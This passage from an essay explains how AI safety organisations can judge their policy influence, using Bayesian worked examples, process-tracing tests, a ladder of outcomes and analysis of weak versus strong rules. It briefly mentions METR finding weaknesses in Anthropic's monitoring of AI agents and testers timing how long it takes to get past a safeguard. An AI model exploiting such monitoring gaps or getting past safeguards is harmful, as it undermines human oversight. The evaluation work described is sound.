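The assessor then finds that the draft's distinctive wording appears in the law. The assessor puts the chance of this at 0.6 if the draft influenced the law, and no higher because legislators often reword what they borrow, and at 0.1 if it did not. Multiplying these by the starting beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The revised belief that the draft influenced the law is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 80%.

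Now suppose the same phrase had already appeared in a developer's safety policy, which both the organisation and the legislator's staff had read. The wording could easily have reached the law without the draft, so the 0.1 rises to 0.5. The calculation becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.30), or about 44%, barely higher than before the assessor looked at the text. This problem is common in AI policy because companies, legislators and safety organisations often borrow from one another. An organisation should therefore search for earlier sources before announcing success.

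Other evidence can still settle the matter. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, distinguishes a hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive, from a smoking-gun test, which strongly confirms a claim that passes it. Here the hoop test is whether the draft arrived before the legislator's staff wrote the clause. A smoking gun might be an email in which an aide asks for permission to copy the draft.

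| Evidence | Chance if the draft mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive wording with a common source | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% | 44% |
| The draft arrived first | 1.0 | 0.7 | 44% | 53% |
| The assessor finds the email | 0.3 | 0.01 | 53% | 97% |
| The assessor searches and finds no email | 0.7 | 0.99 | 53% | 45% |

The last two rows are alternatives. Finding the email would almost prove the claim, but not finding it would lower belief in it only a little, because most aides would never write such an email. If the clause turned out to be older than the draft, belief in the claim would fall to zero.

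The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. An assessor who began at 10% would reach only 40% after finding the distinctive wording, even with no common source. *Bayesian Answers*, a textbook chapter, compares this to a medical test, where a positive result is more likely to be right if the illness is common. Nobody knows how often safety organisations' drafts cause a clause to be included, so it makes sense to try several starting beliefs. The assessor must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by treating an aide's interview and blog post as independent.

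A draft can supply a clause's wording without being the reason the clause exists. If the legislator had already decided to require incident reports, the email would prove only that the organisation helped with the drafting. To show that the organisation influenced the decision itself, the assessor would need evidence of what the legislator planned beforehand. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Andrew Bennett writes that explicit calculations of this kind hold "promise, but not yet proof". Their main practical benefit may be to make an assessor write down how likely the evidence would be if the organisation had done nothing.

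### From attention to lower risk

Organisations often announce success without saying what kind of change they achieved. The possible outcomes can be ranked by importance, and the more important ones are usually harder to prove.

| Rung | Evidence needed | How the gain can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Decision-makers who used to ignore the issue now raise it themselves | Another crisis takes its place |
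| Changed language | Dated versions of a text, and a search for earlier sources | The next draft drops the phrase |
| Formal commitment | An adopted text that says who must do what, and by when | The company amends it, or a legislature repeals it |
| Changed practice | Records or outside tests show that people act differently | Budgets shrink, staff leave or deadlines tighten |
| Lower risk | Serious failures become less likely than they would otherwise have been | Models become more capable, or a competitor skips the safeguard |

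An organisation does not have to go through the stages of influence in order. METR helped Anthropic find weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, and Anthropic fixed some of them. This did not require public attention or a new law.

It is easy to overestimate how much influence a change in wording shows. *When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center, found that American agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. The agencies granted more than half of the requests that sought only clearer wording, but significantly fewer of those that sought a change of substance. Software that compares texts may not detect this difference. Fan and Yao checked their text-similarity tool against human readers and found it unreliable at separating editorial changes from substantive ones.

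An assessor could use the four labels in *DOCKET* (2026), which tests AI tools on public comments. The labels show whether a final rule directly takes up a comment's suggestion, responds to it, only covers the same topic, or opposes it. If an organisation asks for mandatory AI audits and a law discusses audits without requiring them, the law only covers the same topic, and the organisation should not report it as a win.

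The assessor also has to check what a commitment requires. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) distinguishes what a company's safety policy claims from what it commits the company to do. It criticises the policy, for example, for allowing OpenAI's chief executive to override safety recommendations. A commitment with such an exception is poor evidence that anyone will act differently.

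Lower risk is the hardest outcome to establish, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are bad. Suppose a new rule either cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% or has no effect, and an assessor thinks the two equally likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% if the rule works and 90% if it does not. After ten years without one, the assessor's confidence that the rule works should rise only from 50% to 51%.

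Measuring events that happen often is more informative than counting incidents. For example, evaluators can record how many hours skilled testers need to get past a safeguard. Incident counts are less reliable because a law that requires companies to report accidents, as California's SB 53 does, can make the number of known accidents rise while the real number falls.

An assessment should also record when each gain was observed, because developers can later weaken their commitments. Anthropic's scaling policy contained a promise to pause in January 2026, but by March that promise was much weaker. Checking again a year later takes little work and would catch many reversals, but a funder that wants its final report when the grant ends may never ask for a later check.

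### Warning signs

Meetings that lead to no decisions are the most common sign that an organisation has little influence. To guard against this, an organisation can write down, before each series of meetings, which decision it hopes to change and by when. If three deadlines pass and it can only report that relations are improving, it should probably approach someone else.

Commitments without dates are another bad sign. A developer that promises to "work towards" outside testing has no deadline to miss, so nobody can show that it broke its word. The organisation could ask for a first step within three months, such as naming a tester, and even a refusal would be more useful than a promise that nobody can check.

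An organisation may overestimate its influence when a company agrees to do what it already planned. If an organisation asks for a new test in March and the company introduces it in May, the work may have begun before the request, because a large developer may need longer than two months to design a test. Job advertisements, earlier statements and former employees can help to establish what was planned. The organisation could also check whether the company granted any parts of the request that it had no other reason to grant. If the company accepted only the convenient parts, the organisation probably changed little.

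An organisation that has spent its time defending an existing law may have no new result to show. It can support a claim of influence by keeping a record of the amendments opponents proposed and any evidence of why legislators rejected them.

### When success does harm

A weak rule can be worse than none if it blocks a stronger one. Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem, companies may argue that they have only just adjusted to the first rule, and a federal law may displace tougher state laws. Tran and colleagues also cite an argument by Yew and Judge that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. An organisation could make such claims in good faith and, if they are adopted, help the companies avoid binding rules.

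Whether to accept a weak rule depends on how much it reduces the chance of a better one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weak rule would prevent 1 unit of harm and a strong rule 8. If nothing passes this year, there is a 20% chance of getting the strong rule later, which prevents 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units on average. If the weak rule passes and has a chance *p* of later being replaced by the strong one, the average is 8*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*. The two options are equal when *p* is about 9%. The weak rule is therefore better than passing nothing this year if it leaves a 15% chance of the strong one, but worse if it leaves only 5%.

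The calculation leaves out the harm that the weak rule would prevent in the meantime, which counts in favour of the weak rule. It also requires an estimate of *p*, and even experienced lobbyists would struggle to tell 5% from 15%. Changing the text of the law may be easier than improving the estimate. A clause that lets states pass tougher laws keeps open one route to a stronger rule, and a fixed date for reviewing the law gives its supporters another chance to ask for what they gave up.
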